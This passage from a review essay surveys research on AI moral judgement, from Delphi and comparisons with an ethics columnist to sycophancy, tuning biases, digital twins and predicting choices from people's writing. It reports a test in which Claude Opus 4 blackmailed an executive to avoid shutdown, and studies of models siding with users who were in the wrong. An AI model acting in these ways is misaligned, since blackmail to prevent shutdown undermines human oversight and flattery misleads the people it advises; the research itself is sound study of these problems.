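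Frazier and colleagues also point out that swapping the labels would produce a program that favours Goofus. The two programs would distinguish good behaviour from bad equally well.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that gives moral judgements on short descriptions of everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the principles behind them.

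Delphi's developers started with a pretrained language model that had been further trained on common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million of these came from the paid workers' rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, so Delphi learned partly from advice columns and forums, at two removes. It matched the workers' answers on 92.8 percent of the cases held back from training, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. It also handled some changes of context well. For example, it called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

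Delphi scored 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the examples, at most 1,700. The model must therefore have learned most of what it needed before the moral training began. This is good evidence that models absorb ordinary moral norms from general text, even when nobody tries to teach them those norms.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. When asked about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. Most of its training examples are judgments of a single short action, and few of them could have taught it how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

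*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements, can only approximate those judgements, yet in effect tells users what is right when it predicts them for any situation. It also argued that a record of opinion at one moment can't capture how values change through debate and dissent. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They say the workers who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white Americans, and that learning from examples needs to be combined with principles that can overrule shared prejudices, as Rawls concluded in his later work.

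A developer can also choose the writing whose values a model should adopt. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) generated artificial training examples from documents and used them to tune a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, towards the values the documents state or imply. They report that this method did better than other approaches on automatic measures and in head-to-head comparisons of answers. In principle, someone could tune a model on one person's diaries in the same way, but that wouldn't test whether the diarist lived by the values in them.

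### How people rate a model's advice

Several studies have asked people to compare models' advice with an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

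Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so its advice could have drawn on Appiah's own answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 columns published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave it a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's equally useful. People who saw both preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The preference was clear among members of the public (59.6 percent), but not among business students (51.3 percent) or a panel of clergy and academics (55.5 percent), though the panel was too small for its result to be conclusive.

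Matching the styles matters because people may be rating the prose. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral explanations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, and the adults preferred GPT-4's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style, as its title indicates.

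Even with style controlled for, the ratings show only that a model can write advice that readers find useful. None of the readers had written to the column, and nobody checked what the letter writers did or whether they were later glad they had done it.

### Where models and people disagree

Russo and colleagues instead compared verdicts on 1,618 of the retold dilemmas, which had an average of 32 human judgements each. They asked ten models for the same number of judgements, then measured the gap between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of each model's verdicts that were "acceptable". The best models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when nearly everyone on the forum agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 points. If people split evenly, an error that large means the model gave the same verdict, usually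 "acceptable", about 84 percent of the time.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values accounted for 81.6 percent of those the models mentioned, more than twice the share of the top ten among people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent, about four times its share among people. We would expect this if tuning turns a modest preference into a near-certainty, as in the loan example. But Russo and colleagues didn't compare the models before and after tuning, so their results don't show that tuning is the cause. Any one person's answers would also be somewhat narrower than a crowd's, because one person has fewer values.

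Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender didn't help. Giving it a list of values people tend to mention for that kind of dilemma improved its agreement with those people by 64.3 percent. The models had therefore learned to argue from a wider range of values than they normally use, though the researchers had to specify which ones to use.

A model's verdict also depends on how someone asks for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that this mattered more than retelling the conflict from another point of view, which also changed many verdicts. The four models they tested blamed the person telling the story 38.2 percent of the time when asked to choose a verdict from a list, but 9.2 percent of the time when given the story with no instructions. Without instructions, their answers tended towards sympathy and practical advice. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because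 another program inferred the verdicts from these open answers, and even human readers often disagreed about them. But a learner studying what a model had absorbed about blame would get very different answers from a questionnaire and a conversation.

Small wording changes, such as a different day of the week, altered only 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked again with the same wording. Attempts to influence the verdict could backfire. In one story, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea and ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him.

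### What tuning changes

Researchers can test whether tuning causes a bias by comparing a model before and after tuning. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), after first comparing models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, favouring inaction even when acting would do more good.

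Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" whether a woman asked if she should leave her job or if she should stay. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. After comparing tuned and untuned versions of models, the researchers concluded that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

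A learner that treated these answers as a summary of human writing would therefore attribute to people a caution that may come from the tuning. This error could be harmful for life decisions, because Levitt's coin experiment suggests people are already too reluctant to make big changes.

#### Taking the asker's side

Tuning can also reward agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the asker's actions 47 percent more than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts where r/AmItheAsshole had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51 percent of cases.

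In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to side with the user or not to. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

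This creates a problem for any method that learns from users' approval. If a man gives a high rating to a chatbot that tells him his wife was unreasonable, noisy rationality implies that he values such answers. He may value them in the sense that Bob values cigarettes, but he might have asked because he wanted to save his marriage. A developer who tunes a model on his ratings will get one that makes this harder.

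Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some measures of sycophancy count good manners as deference. They had a model rewrite forum replies to sound more understanding while still telling the poster they were wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, yet the rewritten replies scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. Participants in a 200-person experiment preferred the rewritten replies and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them.

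This criticism applies less to the 51 percent figure, which measures verdicts, not tone. But that figure treats the forum's verdict as correct. Isley and colleagues found that even when the forum's top comment and a model both blamed the poster, their participants disagreed with both 27 percent of the time. Some of the models' disagreement with the forum may therefore be ordinary disagreement.

As an alternative, they told each model the same story twice, once as the poster wrote it and once in the third person, and scored it like this:

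deference = share of cases with more blame in the third person + ½ × share with equal blame

A model that took the asker's side would score above 0.5. Three recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and an older open model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56.

A model can score 0.5 even if some of its verdicts change. If 12 percent of them became harsher in the third person and 12 percent milder, the score would still be 0.12 + ½ × 0.76 = 0.50. A third-person version also keeps the poster's choice of facts, so in the wedding example the sister's side would still be missing. The recent models' verdicts therefore don't seem to favour someone merely for being the one asking, but they may still rely too heavily on that person's account.

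Isley and colleagues also found that kindness and deference are hard to separate by instruction. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when they had it reach a judgement first and then revise only the wording.

### Whether models act on the values they state

Once developers give a model tools and tasks, the values it acts on can differ from the ones it states, as a person's can. Hua Shen and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how far they agreed with a range of values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values, in scenarios covering twelve countries and eleven topics. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied a lot between models and situations. But the models chose between descriptions of actions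 and did not carry them out, so the test was closer to the imagined version of the shock experiment than to the real one.

Irrelevant text can also affect such choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before scenarios in which one option was plainly right. Unpleasant anecdotes made a small version of Meta's Llama over 30 percent less likely to choose the right option. Neutral and pleasant anecdotes also made that model do worse, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. Across the models, unpleasant anecdotes made the right choice up to about 10 percent less likely than neutral ones did. Three of the four models were small, and the judgements that GPT-4.1, the largest, made of other people's conduct mostly didn't change significantly.

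Anthropic came closer to testing conduct in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave models control of an invented company's email account, where they could read that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat, which shows that a model can classify an act as wrong and still carry it out. Anthropic designed the situation to leave few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the 96 percent rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

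When a person does this, we can ask whether he is weak-willed or never held the value. The same ambiguity arises for a model, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to its behaviour as much as to Darwin's. But researchers can run a model thousands of times in the same situation, and they can change one sentence and see what happens.

### Does knowing what people value make alignment easier?

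People who worried about advanced AI in the 2000s and 2010s often stressed how hard it would be to specify human values. In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. To rule this out, he would have to add that she must be alive, then uninjured, and so on without end.

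Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that language models weaken this worry. If someone describes the exploding building to GPT-4 and asks whether the man got what he wanted, it gives the answer a sensible person would. Nobody had to write down the thousands of conditions, because the model had learned them from text. Barnett concluded that we now have something close to a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns an ordinary human judgement of it. He also thought that people who had expected this to be very hard should admit that it was easier than they expected.

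Yudkowsky and others replied that this had never been their main worry. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what people want. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In their view, the hard part is making a machine's goals match what it understands, and GPT-4's good answers are no evidence about that. The two versions of the comic-strip program illustrate the distinction, since both have the same knowledge of Gallant and Goofus, but one favours Gallant and the other favours Goofus.

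Barnett had anticipated this reply. His claim was about having a usable specification of values, which people can read and build into training. He didn't claim that a machine that knew the values would adopt them. Developers now use models' judgements to train other models, so the specification has a practical use that a machine's private understanding wouldn't. Whether this refutes the earlier writers depends partly on what they meant, which is a historical question.

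A scoring function can be accurate on ordinary cases and still be a dangerous target, because a capable agent will search for whatever scores highest. Suppose a judge wrongly gives its top score to one bad plan in every thousand. An agent that considers 10,000 plans will find about ten of these. If only one plan deserves the top score, a top-scoring plan chosen at random will be bad about ten times out of eleven. Delphi's approval of $15 million for Christmas presents is a mistake of this kind, and sycophancy may be a mild example of what happens when training pushes a model towards whatever its judges like.

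Barnett's argument is strongest for outcomes that nearly everyone judges alike, such as a mother's death in a fire. Russo and colleagues found that models match people well in such cases and poorly where people disagree. But people rarely need advice when the answer is so widely shared. They are more likely to need it when decent people differ, as they do on whether to turn down a job in another city to look after a mother. A model can predict what most people would say about that choice without being able to predict what a particular person would give up.

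## Predicting a person's choices from their writing

The most direct test of whether a model can predict what a particular person would give up is to hide one of her choices, let the model read what she wrote and ask it to guess the choice. A substitute for behaviour would have to do more than predict, but prediction is the easiest part to score.

As with the marriage decisions in Camilleri's data, the score means little without a baseline. Suppose a program that always predicts the most common choice is right 70 percent of the time, one that is also given each person's age and family situation is right 73 percent of the time, and one that is given their diary as well is right 74 percent of the time. The diary has then added one percentage point. It also matters what the program has to predict. Many studies have it predict an answer to a questionnaire, which is another statement by the person,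 and few have it predict a decision that required the person to give something up.

### Values essays and an ordinary week

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested whether people's behaviour is more closely linked to their own descriptions of their values than to their answers on a standard questionnaire. The 767 participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, which measures the ten values that Markowitz and colleagues looked for in obituaries.

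A program then grouped words that tended to occur together. It found 16 themes in the values essays, such as honesty and religion, and 27 behaviour themes in the accounts of the week, such as chores, gaming and looking after pets. Fourteen of the behaviour themes correlated with at least one theme from the values essays, while only six correlated with any of the questionnaire's ten values.

Boyd and colleagues counted any link with an R² of at least 0.01, meaning that one theme accounts for at least 1 percent of the variation in the other. At 1 percent, if we pick two people at random, the one who wrote more about the value will also have written more about the behaviour roughly 53 percent of the time. Chance would produce only two or three links of this size among the 432 pairs of themes, so most of the links they found are probably real, but links this small would be of little use for predicting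 what any one person did.

Participants also described their own behaviour, so a man who sees himself as a devoted father may mention his children in both essays, however much time he spends with them. Some words, such as "child", counted towards both a value theme and a behaviour theme. The researchers removed such overlaps when they repeated the analysis on the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, and the value words again had more links to behaviour than the questionnaire did. But in that analysis, the values and the behaviour came from the same posts.

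### Interviews, surveys and games for money

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a much more demanding test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An automated interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion, work and family, and played five economic games with real money, including the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were.

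The researchers then gave a language model different information about each person and had it predict that person's answers and choices. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
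| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

For survey answers, the interview closed nearly half of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. The gain came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well (68.7 percent). The breakup study, by contrast, relied on pronouns and articles.

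Some of the gain required no inference about values. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but people still happened to answer about one question in ten while being interviewed. If the model would otherwise have got 60 percent of those right, finding the answers in the transcript could account for up to 4 of the 9 points. For about four questions in ten, the interview contained some basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss.

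The games were the only part with real decisions, and the interviews didn't help predict them. No version of the simulation did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated people behaved too much like textbook economic agents who maximise their earnings, and knowing more about the person didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the shock experiment, in which people were far more generous when they imagined the choice than when they had real money at stake.

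After a smaller model was trained on other participants' responses, its error in the games fell to 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It had learned how people generally play, but almost nothing about which people play differently.

The games are a poor guide to decisions about marriage and careers, though. The sums were small, and a life story may be better evidence of whether someone would move house for her mother than of how she would split money in an experiment. The result shows that good predictions of survey answers don't guarantee good predictions of behaviour, but it doesn't show how well interviews would predict a major decision.

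### Digital twins

Some researchers and companies call such simulations digital twins, meaning models with enough information about one person to respond as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) offered a public dataset for building them, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Its twins predicted answers to further questions 87 percent as accurately as people's own repeated answers did. Such percentages can make a twin look better than it is, since by the same measure Park and colleagues' simulations would score 76 percent from demographics alone.

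For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from this dataset back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so if a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. On average, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

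A twin can score well on this kind of accuracy by staying near the middle of the scale. A better measure for a learner is whether the twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do. The detailed information helped on this measure, but the average correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics. If we pick two people at random, a correlation of 0.20 means that their twins will put them in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent using demographics alone. The outcomes included how willing people were to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job. Even a perfect score on these would have shown only that the twins could predict what people say they would do.

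These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the tests differ. The twins' 500 questions provided little information about subjects in the new studies, such as hiring algorithms, whereas people telling their life stories naturally mention religion, work and family. Peng, Gui and colleagues also point out that an earlier version of the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person. A model with no information about the individual can do well on that measure by rating honesty above fame, as nearly everyone does.

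Park and colleagues have since checked whether their simulations capture individuals. Simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and the actual person 61 percent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. Rich accounts of a person's life can therefore help a model predict that particular person's opinions, at least. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds its simulations from public interviews, but it too tests them on what people said, using interview answers that the model hadn't seen.

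### Value profiles

Much of what a person says in two hours of talk has nothing to do with values. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) studies how much of what a model learns about a person fits into a short description. One model reads a person's past judgements and writes a value profile, a brief description of the values that may explain them. Another model reads only the profile and predicts the person's other judgements. An invented example of a profile is "Puts duties to family above fairness to strangers, and forgives people who admit their mistakes."

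The profiles kept over 70 percent of the predictive information in the judgements. For example, if a person's past judgements reduced a model's prediction error by 10 points, their profile would reduce it by more than 7. When Sorensen sorted people into groups by their profiles, the groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. So people of the same age and sex can differ a great deal in their values, and a few sentences can capture much of that difference.

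A profile also has the advantage that its subject can read it and object if, for example, she disagrees that she puts family first. She couldn't check a list of a thousand numbers. But Sorensen's method produces text from judgements, while a learner with a diary has to use text to predict a choice. Research on advice also suggests that a person may judge others by one standard and live by another.

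### What children's essays predict

The longest comparison of people's writing with their later lives comes from the National Child Development Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of March 1958. In 1969, when the participants were 11, researchers asked them to imagine that they were 25 and write about their lives. Researchers have transcribed over 10,000 of these essays, and the participants have reported on their work, health and families for decades.

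*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used the essays, which average about 250 words, to predict the children's test scores and how far they eventually went in education. The essays predicted final education about as well as teachers' ratings did and better than genetic data did. All three together explained 38 percent of the differences in final education, which is high for a life outcome. In an earlier competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research groups had nearly 13,000 survey variables, and the best predictions explained about 20 percent of the differences in school grades.

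Even so, this is weak evidence that the essays reveal values. The program used vocabulary, readability and spelling mistakes as well as meaning, and the variety of a child's vocabulary was one of the most consistently useful predictors. A child who writes well at 11 is likely to pass exams at 16, whatever he wants from life. How long someone stays in education also depends on ability, money and other people's decisions as well as on choice.

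In *Do children's expectations about future physical activity predict their physical activity* (2020), Pongiglione, Kern and colleagues came closer to testing whether wishes predict behaviour. They hand-coded 500 of the essays for whether the children imagined themselves doing sport, as in "On Sundays the 3 of us go horse riding", and trained a program to code the rest. They compared the results with how often 8,866 of the writers said they exercised between ages 23 and 55.

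Boys who imagined an active life in their essays were more likely to exercise at least once a week at 23, 42, 50 and 55, though not at 33. The link held after the researchers allowed for how much sport the children already did, their health and their family background, so the essays contained information that the children's behaviour at the time didn't. For girls, the link appeared only at 33. Pongiglione and colleagues suggest that people may need a supportive social setting to act on such an identity. At 23, 43 percent of the men played sport every week, compared with 22 percent of the women. If a girl wrote that she would be a keen swimmer but later lacked the time and company for it, her essay was still good evidence of what she wanted.

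The exercise was self-reported. People also decide every week whether to exercise, so this doesn't test predictions of rare decisions. But the children wrote the essays years before the behaviour, which is an advantage over interviews with adults.

### When people say what they will do

People sometimes write what they are going to choose. In *Words or Deeds?*, one of the few studies to compare people's words with separately recorded decisions, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use such statements. Forty-two people in China each played a repeated game against five chatbots. In every round the player and the chatbot could talk, and then each decided whether to cooperate or defect. A player earned most by defecting while the other cooperated. The researchers had eight language models predict the resulting 1,260 decisions.

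The models reached an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance) when given only players' earlier decisions, 0.70 when given only conversation, and 0.79 when given both. Conversation therefore added nothing detectable once a model had a player's earlier decisions.

Adding the round's conversation raised accuracy from 76 to 95 percent when players kept their word but lowered it from 65 to 17 percent when they broke it, and these effects cancelled out in the average. The models overestimated how often players would keep their word. When a player announced a move he hadn't yet made in that game, the models put the chance that he would make it at 69 percent on average, but players did so only 40 percent of the time.

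The players had a motive to mislead, because a promise to cooperate might persuade the chatbot to cooperate too. Of their statements about what they would do, 96 percent promised cooperation, and players broke more than a quarter of those promises. A woman who writes in her diary that she will take the job in Bristol isn't trying to influence anyone, so her statement is probably more reliable than a player's. A model that doesn't adjust for the audience will give both the same weight.

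For marriages and careers, there is no record of earlier decisions that would make a person's words redundant, so the 0.70 from conversation alone may be the more relevant figure. It is still hard to interpret, because the conversation includes talk from earlier rounds, in which players may have mentioned their previous moves. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues on games that people played only once. GPT-5 predicted players' choices from what they had said beforehand more accurately on average than human forecasters did, but it was much worse at predicting defection than cooperation.

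### Why invented lives can't settle the question

Novels contain major decisions, along with hundreds of pages about the people who make them. In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used novels to build LifeChoice, a test with 1,462 decisions from 388 books. In one example from *Les Misérables*, a court is about to condemn an innocent man because he looks like Jean Valjean, an ex-convict who has become a respected mayor. The model being tested has to choose whether Valjean keeps silent, helps the man escape, looks for a legal loophole or gives himself up.

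The best system, which used GPT-4 to find the passages most relevant to each decision, was right 67.95 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Three students who read the full text of novels they hadn't heard of scored 92.01 percent, though on only six books. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might do better.

Xu and colleagues replaced the names and left out very popular titles to reduce the risk that models had been trained on the books or discussions of them. GPT-4 was clearly more accurate on books with over 5,000 online reviews, which suggests that it had memorized some of those plots. It did about as well on less popular books as on books published after its training ended.

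Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 11 characters for *HEART-Bench* to avoid using published plots. They gave each character a personality profile, and a language model wrote 1,000 memories to fit it. Language models then proposed what each character would do in 64 situations, and psychologists chose or corrected the response that best fitted the profile. This produced 673 multiple-choice questions in which the wrong answers were mostly what other characters would do. The models tested were given some of the memories but not the profile.

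Chance was again 25 percent, and without memories the models did little better. With memories, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 64.9 percent. On a subset of 150 questions, four psychology students averaged 80.8 percent and the best model scored 64.0 percent. When the models were given another character's memories instead, they did worse than chance, so they were clearly using what they read.

Neither test can show that a model would infer a real person's values correctly, because an author made the writing and the choice fit each other. A novelist who wants a character to turn himself in usually shows the character's conscience at work some chapters earlier. In HEART-Bench, one profile determined both the memories and the correct answers, so a model that infers the profile will do well. Nobody knows whether real people have a stable set of values that explains both what they write and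 what they do.

Real writers can also mislead a reader through dishonesty or poor self-knowledge, which the calculations about Darwin's note allowed for. This hardly applies to HEART-Bench's characters, because their memories were created to express their profiles. And real choices depend on accidents that a novelist would cut, such as a second job offer the day before the deadline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between fictional characters and real people.

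A model that can't follow a tidy invented story will probably struggle with a messy real one, but a low score on invented lives doesn't always mean the model can't follow the story. Some questions depend on very fine differences. In one HEART-Bench example, all four options have the character file the same complaint and differ only in whether she recruits allies, moralises or blames someone. A model could fail such a question and still predict correctly whether a woman would leave her job.

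### A decisive test

None of these studies tests whether a model can predict a major, one-off decision from what a real person wrote while making it. The childhood essays are linked to real outcomes but contain no deliberation about them, and the real decisions in the game had little consequence.

The missing study would need a decision with a deadline and an official record, such as whether to accept a place on a teacher-training course. The researchers would recruit people who had an offer but hadn't replied, and ask for dated diary entries, messages or forum posts in which they had already discussed it. Recruiting before the decision would include people who go on to decline, whereas the breakup study included only people whose relationships had ended. After the deadline, the colleges would confirm who had enrolled.

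The researchers would also remove anything written after a person had made up her mind. If her last message says "I've told them yes", a model needs no knowledge of her values to predict that she will enrol. For the rest, the model would make several predictions from different information:

| What the model sees | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| The share of people who usually accept | How predictable the decision is without knowing anything about the person |
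| Her demographics, past jobs and the terms of the offer | How much her circumstances and past behaviour explain |
| The same, and her own estimate of how likely she is to accept | How much the researchers could learn by simply asking her |
| All of this and her writing | What the writing adds |
| All of this, but with another applicant's writing in place of hers | Whether the gain comes from what she in particular wrote |

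Her own estimate is a demanding baseline, and most of the studies above lack a comparable one. If people can estimate how likely they are to accept as accurately as a model given their diaries, the diaries aren't needed to predict the choice, though they may still explain it.

Researchers could also have a model turn each person's writing into a value profile, then predict her choices from only the profile and her circumstances. If the profile worked as well as the full text, the gain would probably come from her values. If it worked much worse, the model may have been relying on facts in her writing, such as her landlord's refusal to release her from a lease.

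The researchers could make sure that the outcome wasn't in the training data by storing the model's predictions before the deadline, when there was no outcome yet. A study of old diaries would instead need a model whose training ended before the outcome became public. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) took a similar precaution with survey data, testing a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in April 2023 on answers released in October 2024.

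If the writing corrects the model's guess for 12 percent of people and spoils a correct guess for 8 percent, accuracy rises by four percentage points. The study would need about 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain. The researchers should also report the results separately for people who accepted and people who declined. If 70 percent accept, a model could do well overall while missing most of those who declined, just as the models in the game missed most of the broken promises.

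People who agree to hand over their diaries may be unusually open, so the result might not apply to others. Asking everyone to write something new would reduce this problem, but writing down reasons can change a person's attitude. The researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning half of a separate group to write about their decision and comparing how many in each half enrolled.

Even a clear success wouldn't show whether the model had inferred values or only recognised the signs that someone is about to accept an offer. A harder test would be to predict a different decision from the same writing. If a woman's writing about the course also helped a model predict whether she moved closer to her parents two years later, the model would have learned something about her beyond her decision about the course.
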